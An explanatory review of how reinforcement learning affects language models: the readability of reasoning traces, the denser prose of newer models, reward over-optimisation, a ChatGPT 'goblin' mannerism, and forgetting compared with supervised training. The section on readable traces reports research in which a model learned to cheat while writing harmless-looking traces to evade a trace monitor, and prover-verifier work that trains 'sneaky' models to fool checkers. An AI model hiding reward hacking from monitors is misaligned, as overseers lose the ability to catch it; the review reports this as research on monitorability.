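Both providers were supposed to be running the same model, so training can't explain the difference. The first provider had probably set it up badly, since its version also gave more wrong answers. On the questions with the least legible original traces, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new provider's. Jose replied that the criticism was convincing and that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He added that the grader had also scored some legible traces as very hard to follow.

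Jose also tested whether models use the illegible text. Sullivan and Koller report that removing it considerably lowered performance, and they infer that the text was meaningful to the models. The drop could also come from the gaps themselves, since models don't normally produce traces with gaps in them. Removing the same amount of legible text from other traces would show how much the gaps alone lower performance. In another of Jose's experiments, with 100 responses to each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall correlation with correctness. More legible traces went with better answers on some questions and worse answers on others.

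### Is there a limit to drift?

Sullivan and Koller give a mathematical account of language drift, the movement of a model's text away from ordinary human language during training. They treat human language as a fixed probability distribution $P$ over traces and answers, and define the drift of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

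where $x$ is a prompt, $z$ a trace and $y$ an answer. Nobody can compute $P$, but the definition is enough to prove things about drift.

Their first theorem is that rewarding only correct answers permits unlimited drift. Suppose there are only two possible traces, one in plain English and one garbled, and both lead to the correct answer, so they earn the same reward. People write the plain one 99% of the time. If the model writes it 50% of the time, its drift is 0.64, which rises to 4.50 at 1% and 9.06 at 0.01%.

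The general proof mixes the starting model with a hypothetical policy that always writes the trace least likely in human language and then the right answer. As that policy's share of the mixture grows, the reward never falls, but the probability of every other trace approaches zero, so the drift grows without limit.

The second theorem is that SFT does limit drift. Suppose 90% of the example traces are in plain English and the model starts out writing plain English half the time. If that rate fell, the SFT loss would rise, and it would become very large as the rate approached zero. Training that never increases the loss therefore can't push the rate below 50%. This only protects readability if the examples are readable, because SFT on garbled traces would teach the model to write them. In practice, the limit could also be high enough to allow a lot of drift.

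These theorems describe what each kind of training allows. In the proof about rewards, a training run is any sequence of models whose reward never falls, even one that real updates wouldn't produce. The proof also leaves out other constraints that might limit drift, such as a KL penalty. Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR doesn't in itself cause drift, and that a particular SFT run may drift more than a particular RLVR run.

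### Must better answers mean less readable traces?

The third theorem seems more worrying. Sullivan and Koller prove that for any limit on drift, a model with a looser limit could earn more reward. They take this to mean that developers must accept increasing drift to keep improving the most advanced models with RLVR.

The proof depends on the fact that drift covers answers as well as traces. For a given prompt, the divergence splits into two parts:

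$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(z,y)\,\|\,\pi(z,y)) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(z)\,\|\,\pi(z)) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(y\mid z)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid z))\big].$$

The first part measures how far the traces have moved, and the second measures how far the answers have moved, given the traces. Suppose a model writes exactly the traces that people write, so the first part is zero, and people get the answer right 90% of the time, whichever trace they write. If the model is right 99% of the time, its drift is 0.14. The drift rises to 0.37 at 99.9%, 0.60 at 99.99%, and infinity at 100%. It rises only because the model gives the right answer more often, while the traces remain just as readable.

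Sullivan and Koller concede that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it should still count as language drift. Their example is a problem that people nearly always get wrong. If a model wrote the same reasoning traces that people usually write but then gave the right answer, its reasoning would be wrong and its conclusion correct, so its words could no longer have their ordinary meaning.

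But the model can instead write the rare human trace that solves the problem. Suppose one person in a thousand solves it with a clear, correct argument, and the model learns to write such arguments 99% of the time. Its drift is 4.59, slightly more than the 4.50 of the model that garbled 99% of its traces. Drift therefore can't distinguish a model that has become good at maths from one that has become unreadable.

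The theorem doesn't show that traces have to become illegible, because in the proof the best possible policy can write any traces, including only readable ones, as long as the answer is right. A real model has limited computation and might find some answers more easily through unreadable text. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Sullivan and Koller didn't test the theorem in their experiments. They cite the drop in performance from DeepSeek's language reward as support, but that drop was slight.

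### How much drift occurs in practice

Their experiments instead compare RLVR with SFT. They trained three small base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each model, they did five runs of SFT on the dataset's written solutions and five of RLVR.

The legibility test cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three instruct models then tried to guess the trained model's final answer from the partial trace, without seeing the question. A guess succeeded if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In a second test, the other four runs of the same model with the same training method did the guessing.

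The legibility rows in the table give the area under the curve of differences between RLVR and SFT. A negative number means the RLVR traces were harder to follow.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy after RLVR** | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| **Accuracy after SFT** | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| **Legibility to instruct models** | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| **The same, at similar accuracy** | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
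| **Legibility to other runs** | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| **The same, at similar accuracy** | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Sullivan and Koller explain the difference between the models by what each could do before training. After answering a problem, the base models went on to invent and answer new questions, and the check graded only the last answer. Qwen's last answer was correct on 20% of the problems, and on another 41% its first answer was correct but it kept writing. It could therefore earn most of its extra reward just by learning to stop after its first answer. The two figures add up to only 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, so these models had to learn new behaviour. Sullivan and Koller propose that drift is a side effect of learning to solve problems that the starting model can't.

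Chance may be part of the reason. At the start of training, a group of 64 Llama responses would contain about one with a correct final answer, and the update would reinforce whatever wording that response happened to use. A group of Qwen responses would contain about 13, and the quirks in their wording would tend to cancel out.

In the second test, the Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR were worse at following one another's traces than the models trained with SFT were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction, which is what the indifference explanation predicts. However, the SFT runs all learned from the same written solutions, which gave them an advantage in reading one another's traces. The RLVR models might also be worse at reading partial traces in general. Researchers could check this by testing whether each run follows its own traces better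 than those of the other runs.

The results have other limits. Sullivan and Koller didn't measure the legibility of the starting models' traces, so the experiments show that RLVR produced less legible traces than SFT on written solutions, but not that it made any model's traces less legible than before. Only one of the three models could already do the task, and its results might differ from the others' for an unrelated reason. The drift was also mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog, and the RLVR-trained Llama model wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", which is careless but easy to understand.

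### Why readable traces matter

Readable traces matter most to people who check whether a model is behaving safely. A trace may reveal that an agent plans to cheat on a task before it does, but only if the monitor can understand it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists trace monitoring as one of several layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review. A user who never opens the trace may not care how it reads, and dense prose in the final answer is a separate problem.

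That monitor is often another model. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* points out that developers on a budget may rely on weaker models to check stronger ones, so the weaker models must be able to follow the stronger models' traces. If separate runs do drift in different directions, even a monitor with the same training as the model it checks might misread the traces.

Readable traces can still be misleading. DeepSeek used examples that taught R1 to reason as "I" because users find a first-person style more engaging. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or use no pronoun. DeepSeek warns that the style is its own design choice and may lead people to trust the model too much. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) finds that correct answers to school maths problems often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems.

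Reinforcement learning can also make traces more useful to a monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that traces sometimes came to reflect a model's actual computation better early in RLVR. This improvement depended heavily on the training data, and both varied data and instruction-following data were critical. Higher reasoning scores did not necessarily come with more transparent traces.

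Rewarding traces for how they look can teach a model to hide its cheating. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites an experiment in which researchers penalised bad reasoning in the trace, and the model learned to cheat while writing harmless-looking traces. DeepSeek's language reward probably carries less of this risk, because a model that openly describes a plan to cheat can still earn the full reward if it writes in the right language.

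## What makes the answers themselves worse to read?

Most users never open the reasoning trace, so the readability of the answer matters more to them. Two kinds of reward can make answers harder to read. A reward for correct or brief answers doesn't measure whether readers can follow them. A reward for good writing must use a substitute for the reader's judgement, such as similarity to a human example or a model's prediction of what raters will like, and training can raise that score without improving the text.

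Controlled experiments have produced both effects. The evidence about current commercial models is much weaker, because outsiders can't repeat their training.

### Summaries that scored well and read badly

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a small neural network to summarise news articles. They first taught it to reproduce human summaries, then continued with reinforcement learning. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human summary's wording reappears in the same order. In a third version, they combined the reinforcement learning loss with the original supervised loss:

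$$L_{\text{mixed}}=\gamma L_{\text{RL}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\text{supervised}}.$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, but the two losses have different scales, so the supervised part mattered more than that number implies.

Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
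| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Then both losses together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote the least readable summaries. Its readability was 2.6 points lower than the starting model's, a drop that is very unlikely to be chance with 500 ratings per model. The most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences towards the end. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, so fragments can earn credit without forming a sentence. One summary of a motor racing story included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary of the same story scored 41.58.

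Changing the overlap score didn't solve the problem. When Paulus and colleagues rewarded matching pairs of words instead, the summaries nearly always reached the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) replaced the ROUGE-L overlap score with a learned reward. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles and gave significantly higher ratings to those from the model trained on the learned reward, although those summaries had lower ROUGE scores. Two of them contained redundant sentences, compared with six when ROUGE-L was the reward.

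### Solutions that people struggled to check

A reward for correctness can also harm readability. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one response, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. A small KL penalty during training didn't prevent this.

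To measure the loss, the researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was valid. They told participants to overlook faults in the language and showed them a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would be right about half the time. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

The checkers were reliable on the starting model's solutions but slower and less accurate on the trained model's. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where people most need to catch mistakes.

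The time limit makes it hard to tell what caused the errors, because someone with 45 seconds might fail to check a long solution even if every sentence were clear. Giving people unlimited time would help separate the effect of length from the effect of garbled wording.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested a way to keep solutions readable. They wanted a model whose solutions are correct and convince a checker (completeness), and a checker that rejects every incorrect solution from any model of the same family (soundness). They approached this by training two models in alternating rounds:

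1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A large model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

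By the end, people could check the helpful solutions just as well as they could check the starting model's. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model rewarded for correctness alone, a shortfall the paper calls a "legibility tax".

The method's success depended on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and one solution opened with a long series of promises to define "useful concepts" and then gave a man's age as 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover also led to poor legibility. These failures may have occurred partly because the researchers hadn't tuned the settings for those sizes.

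The legibility tax may also be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model only to be correct and a second to rewrite its solutions so they are easy to check. The first model can then reason in whatever way works best.

### Dense prose in recent models

Users of newer models complain more about prose that packs too much into too few words than about broken sentences. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, October 2026) counts features that earlier research has linked to reading difficulty, with examples from the models' own output.

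| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Relative clause without its optional "that" | "the best genres you could pick" |
| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" |
| Inanimate subject with a verb that usually needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |
| Three or more nouns together | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Related words far apart | "had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims" |
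| Word pairs absent from a large reference collection | "was verified red against the original" |

The study also measured perplexity, using a simple model that predicts each word from the previous two.

Clark and colleagues collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays. They used nine leading or near-leading models (four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) and, where possible, five small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. Another Claude model simulated the user in the conversations and coding sessions.

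The models' writing was compared with film and television subtitles for chat, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for coding, and 2,934 highly graded essays by US school students. All nine larger models used more inanimate subjects and rarer word combinations than the students did. In conversation, most of them also strung more nouns together, put related words further apart and dropped "that" more often than the subtitles did.

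These baselines are imperfect. The findings on inanimate subjects and rare combinations rely only on the essays, because the study has no human scores for those features in chat or coding. A leading model probably has a larger vocabulary than a school student, which could explain some of its rarer combinations. Subtitles are mostly scripted dialogue, and people explaining how to rent a flat would also write differently from how film characters talk.

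The second comparison avoids the problem of finding matching human text. Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which produced a paraphrase with roughly the same meaning. If a feature became rarer after translation, the model could have expressed the same content without it. This comparison produced the earlier finding that leading models overuse rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that". The models also used fewer clauses that kept the "that", which suggests they tend to leave out optional words.

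Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so it would probably make good human prose plainer too. Translating the student essays in the same way would show how much. The translation can't be making all text plainer to the same degree, because among the small models, word combinations changed little or not at all for the Llama models and the Olmo base model.

Within the Olmo family, the effects were larger in the instruct model than in the base model, and largest in the reasoning model, where they were as large as in the leading models. This is the study's most direct evidence on the effects of different training stages, but each stage changes more than one thing. Because of a technical fault, the Olmo reasoning model also ran with a different system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation).

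More capable models don't have to be harder to read. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and in eight of them the models' 95% intervals didn't overlap.

These features can make sentences harder to process in laboratory experiments. But Clark and colleagues didn't test any readers, so their study doesn't show whether people took longer to read these answers or misunderstood them.

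### What a length penalty does to grammar

Clark and colleagues suspect that dense prose comes from rewarding correct answers while pressing models to use fewer tokens. They tested part of this idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. The reward for a sentence $y$ was

$$R(x,y)=c(x,y)\,f(y)-\lambda|y|,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the sentence describes the event $x$ correctly, $f$ is 1 if it has the right format, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. Each event allowed at least two correct wordings. For instance, the model could write "the book the professor wrote" or "the book that the professor wrote", which is one token longer.

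Some runs also had a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If a short version saves $\Delta$ tokens and both versions are correct, the best policy under this objective satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(\text{short})}{\pi^*(\text{long})}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{short})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{long})}+\frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model uses each version half the time and the short one saves one token. With the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ at 0.04, a length penalty of 0.01 per token raises the short version's share to 56%. A penalty of 0.03 raises it to 68%, and 0.1 raises it to 92%. Without the KL penalty, the share has no such limit and can keep rising for as long as training continues.

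The experiment fits this account. Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model drop the optional "that" more than 98% of the time, whereas people are more likely to include it when the next words are hard to predict. With the KL penalty, the preference for short versions grew more gradually. The habit also spread to phrases that hadn't appeared in training, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)", but much less to other kinds of grammar. Only one of four unrelated constructions shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the KL penalty.

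In the runs with neither penalty, preference for the short version ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. This fits the earlier account of drift when the reward doesn't depend on style, and such drift doesn't consistently lead towards dense prose.

Clark and colleagues also had to modify GRPO to keep the length penalty weak. Suppose all 16 responses to a prompt are correct, and half are one token longer than the other half. Standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the shorter responses get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1, however small the penalty weight $\lambda$ is. Once a model answers nearly every prompt correctly, a tiny length penalty can become its main training signal.

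The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar, but dropping "that" is far milder than the jargon users complain about. It also doesn't show whether such a penalty shaped any commercial model. Rewards for correctness alone often make outputs longer, as they did for R1-Zero and in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment.

### "Claudish" and GPT-5.2

Users call the writing style of Claude Code and similar coding agents "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for the style, describes it as compact technical vocabulary, such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", packed into very concise statements about complicated relationships. Many of the terms come from established technical fields, but few readers know all of those fields.

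At a developer town hall in late January 2026, a questioner told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes his reply: "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, and that because its capacity is limited, it sometimes neglects one thing to focus on another.

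Altman's account is credible evidence that the writing got worse and that OpenAI's priorities had something to do with it. But he describes OpenAI putting less effort into teaching GPT-5.2 to write well, which could have made it worse than GPT-4.5 even if training on code did no harm to its prose. To find out whether that training did harm, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-5.2's writing before and after its reinforcement learning.

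Neither this evidence nor Jackson Kernion's explanation for the decline in Claude's writing isolates reinforcement learning as the cause, because successive commercial models differ in too many ways.

Readers may also be tired of familiar mannerisms. The blogger cmart (2026) complains in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* of "short punchy sentences" that are instantly recognisable as Claude's. Such sentences aren't hard to understand, so he is objecting to a different fault from the one Clark and colleagues measured.

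Models can write more like people overall and still have many of these habits. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which compared articles by people and ten models on 9,974 topics. Opus 5.5's overall choice of words was closer to the human articles than Opus 5's, with a divergence of 0.052 instead of 0.064. But Graphite also found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did.

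Fatigue with a mannerism should grow the more often people see it, whereas difficulty with unfamiliar jargon should shrink. Deng says people who know Claudish can understand it immediately. Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read*, agrees that practice could help, but only up to the limits of working memory. Researchers could give the same answers to new and experienced users and measure reading time, comprehension and annoyance separately. If experienced users understood the answers well but disliked them more, fatigue would be the better explanation.

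### When a learned reward stops tracking quality

Rewarding text that people like does not fully solve the problem, because in RLHF the reward comes from a reward model that only approximately predicts people's judgements. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes the typical result. In over-optimisation, the learned reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers improves, peaks and then declines. Unlike ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, over-optimisation increases the reward on new prompts too, but the reward no longer reflects what users want.

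A small example shows how this happens. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are poor and have a learned reward of 0, and 39.9% are good and have a reward of 2. The remaining 0.1% are padded, confident answers that are no use to anyone, but the reward model mistakenly gives them 4. Applying the exponential update from earlier at increasing strength gives these results:

| Strength of update | Average learned reward | Good answers | Padded answers |
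|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.70 | 81.8% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.19 | 85.9% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 3.00 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| 4 | 3.76 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

At first, good answers tend to get higher reward, so training makes them more common. Once most answers are good, training acts mainly on the difference between good answers and padded ones, and the reward model wrongly scores the padded ones higher. A developer who tested the reward model on the starting model's answers would probably miss this error, because it affects only one in a thousand of them.

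Kirchner and colleagues deliberately caused this kind of collapse by rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. They ended each round when the prover's accuracy on the training problems fell below 20%, then trained a new verifier on examples that included solutions from that round. The collapse generally took longer to appear in later rounds, so updating a reward model with the policy's latest output can make the reward model harder to exploit. The only test of whether this helped people check the solutions was a small pilot study with design flaws, which found no clear benefit.

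Lambert describes a way to detect over-optimisation with a second reward model. Anthropic researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained one reward model on each half. They trained a language model against the first reward model and used the second only for testing. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the first reward model no longer came with higher scores from the second. This test can reveal errors specific to one reward model, but if the raters behind both halves share a bias, both reward models will learn it.

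### The bias towards length

Length is one such bias. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training on human feedback rewards longer outputs. Lambert says a typical result of over-optimisation is verbose, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful.

A reward model can learn this bias even from sensible raters. The usual model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

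$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}},$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are their rewards. Suppose raters prefer answers that are 100 words longer 62% of the time, because the extra words usually contain something useful. A reward model could fit this by adding 0.5 to the reward for every 100 words. It would then predict that people will prefer an answer with 300 words of padding 82% of the time. Real raters would soon lose patience, but if the preference data contain few heavily padded answers, the reward model has little chance to learn that.

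This bias pushes answers to be longer, the opposite of a length penalty. Clark and colleagues therefore think the pressure towards dense prose is more likely to come from training with verifiable rewards than from human feedback. Preference training would better explain answers that are too long.

Human ratings might also explain some mannerisms. Raters usually compare two answers at a time, whereas regular users read hundreds. A striking phrase might win a single comparison but irritate users by its fiftieth appearance, and rating answers separately wouldn't capture that irritation. This may answer cmart's objection that centuries of competition for readers didn't push human writing toward Claude's style.

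### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

The best-documented case of a reward spreading a mannerism is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

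The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where it occurred. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The setting included instructions to use playful language, which explained part of the difference but not why the habit was growing from one model to the next.

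OpenAI then compared responses to the same task from its reinforcement learning runs and found that the Nerdy reward favoured those that mentioned creatures. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because holding the task constant rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high rewards.

OpenAI tracked the habit during training in responses written with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups, although only responses with the instructions could earn the Nerdy reward. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from responses with the instructions to those without them. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this more directly.

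Reusing the model's output probably made the repetition worse. Some responses from reinforcement learning later became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can make a model even more likely to produce the same words. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found too many uses of "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

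OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy setting, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

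## Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised training?

Several research groups have trained copies of the same model with reinforcement learning and with SFT, then checked what each copy forgot. The copies trained with reinforcement learning usually forgot less, often by a wide margin. But poorly tuned SFT accounts for part of that margin, and models trained with reinforcement learning also forgot a good deal when they had to learn several unfamiliar tasks in a row.

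### Equal gains, different losses

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one of three tasks: maths problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They did the reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They did the SFT on the same prompts with example responses, which came from DeepSeek-R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. To measure how well the model kept its earlier abilities, they used IFEval, MMLU, two tests of common sense, one of truthfulness and one of programming.

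A model can forget little simply because it learned little, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings, and for each method kept those with the best combinations of target accuracy and retention. At equal target accuracy, the models trained with reinforcement learning had nearly the same average retention score as before training, while the score of those trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had fallen a lot. The gap was widest in maths, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss on other tasks. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so larger models didn't avoid the problem.

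The maths comparison may put SFT at a disadvantage, because R1's long reasoning traces look little like a small instruct model's solutions, so SFT on them has to change the model's style as well as its accuracy. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the source of the examples matters, with SFT on responses from Qwen3-32B causing much broader forgetting in a 12B Gemma model than in a 14B Qwen model. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the SFT-trained Qwen model even scored higher than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

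### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that one number predicts forgetting under either method. It is the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

Developers can compute this without any data from the old tasks, which makes the claim useful if it is true.

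The researchers compared the methods on a task small enough to run about 500 times per method. They first trained a small network on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For each digit, the network chose among ten labels. Any even label was correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones.

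Suppose the starting network sees a 4 and gives each even label a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04, so it is right 80% of the time. Training could raise this to 99% by giving each even label 0.198 and each odd label 0.002. The divergence would then be

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.16}{0.198}+0.2\ln\frac{0.04}{0.002}\approx 0.43.$$

If SFT instead taught the network to give the label 0 a probability of 0.99, and shrank the other nine probabilities in proportion, the divergence would be 3.43. Both networks would be right at least 99% of the time, but the second would differ much more from the original network.

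Across the runs, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and the same curve fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning. The size of the change in the network's weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

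In a more direct test, the researchers calculated the mixture of correct labels for each picture that was closest to the starting network's own probabilities, and used that mixture for SFT. In the example, the mixture would give each even label a fifth of the time. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, they used SFT to train a model on responses from one already trained with reinforcement learning, and the new model's trade-off matched that of reinforcement learning. Both results suggest that what a model learns to write matters more than the algorithm used to train it.

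Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the closest policy that always succeeds. This policy keeps the starting model's correct responses in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. Its distance from the starting model, with the trained policy now first in the divergence, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=-\ln p,$$

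where $p$ is the starting model's success rate on the prompt. If it already succeeds 80% of the time, the distance is 0.22. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the distance is 4.61. Even the smallest sufficient change is therefore large when the task is new to the model. Real neural networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge, so they may move further than this.

The successful policy closest to the starting model can also write worse than that model. In the earlier example of a hard problem, keeping only the correct responses raised the share of garbled text from 10% to 53%.

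### A second comparison, with a weaker correlation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen instruct models on IFEval-style constraints, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. After each run, they measured the average loss in score on five other tests, two of them safety tests. The table shows the results for the larger models in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

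| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

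The GRPO models forgot less than the SFT models in every row and learned more in three. The Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate was 41.6% before training. After training on Countdown, it was 42.0% with GRPO and zero with SFT. The zero suggests that the SFT model had stopped giving usable answers to ordinary requests, perhaps because it answered them as if they were number puzzles.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether KL divergence predicts forgetting, and found a correlation of only 0.52. Squaring that shows that divergence explains 27% of the variation in forgetting, far below the 71% in *RL's Razor*, although the 71% comes from fitting a curve instead of a straight line. The next table gives the loss on other tests for the two smaller models, with the KL divergence in brackets. Self-SFT means training on correct responses that the starting model wrote itself.

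| Model and target task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

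Much of the disagreement comes from pooling the tasks. Divergences are far larger on Countdown than on IFEval or MMLU, for both GRPO and SFT. GRPO on Countdown moved the Llama model further than Self-SFT on MMLU did, yet caused no forgetting on average. Within tasks, the correlation is about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each correlation rests on only six results, but they suggest that the same divergence goes with different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. A developer couldn't apply a safe divergence limit from one task to another.

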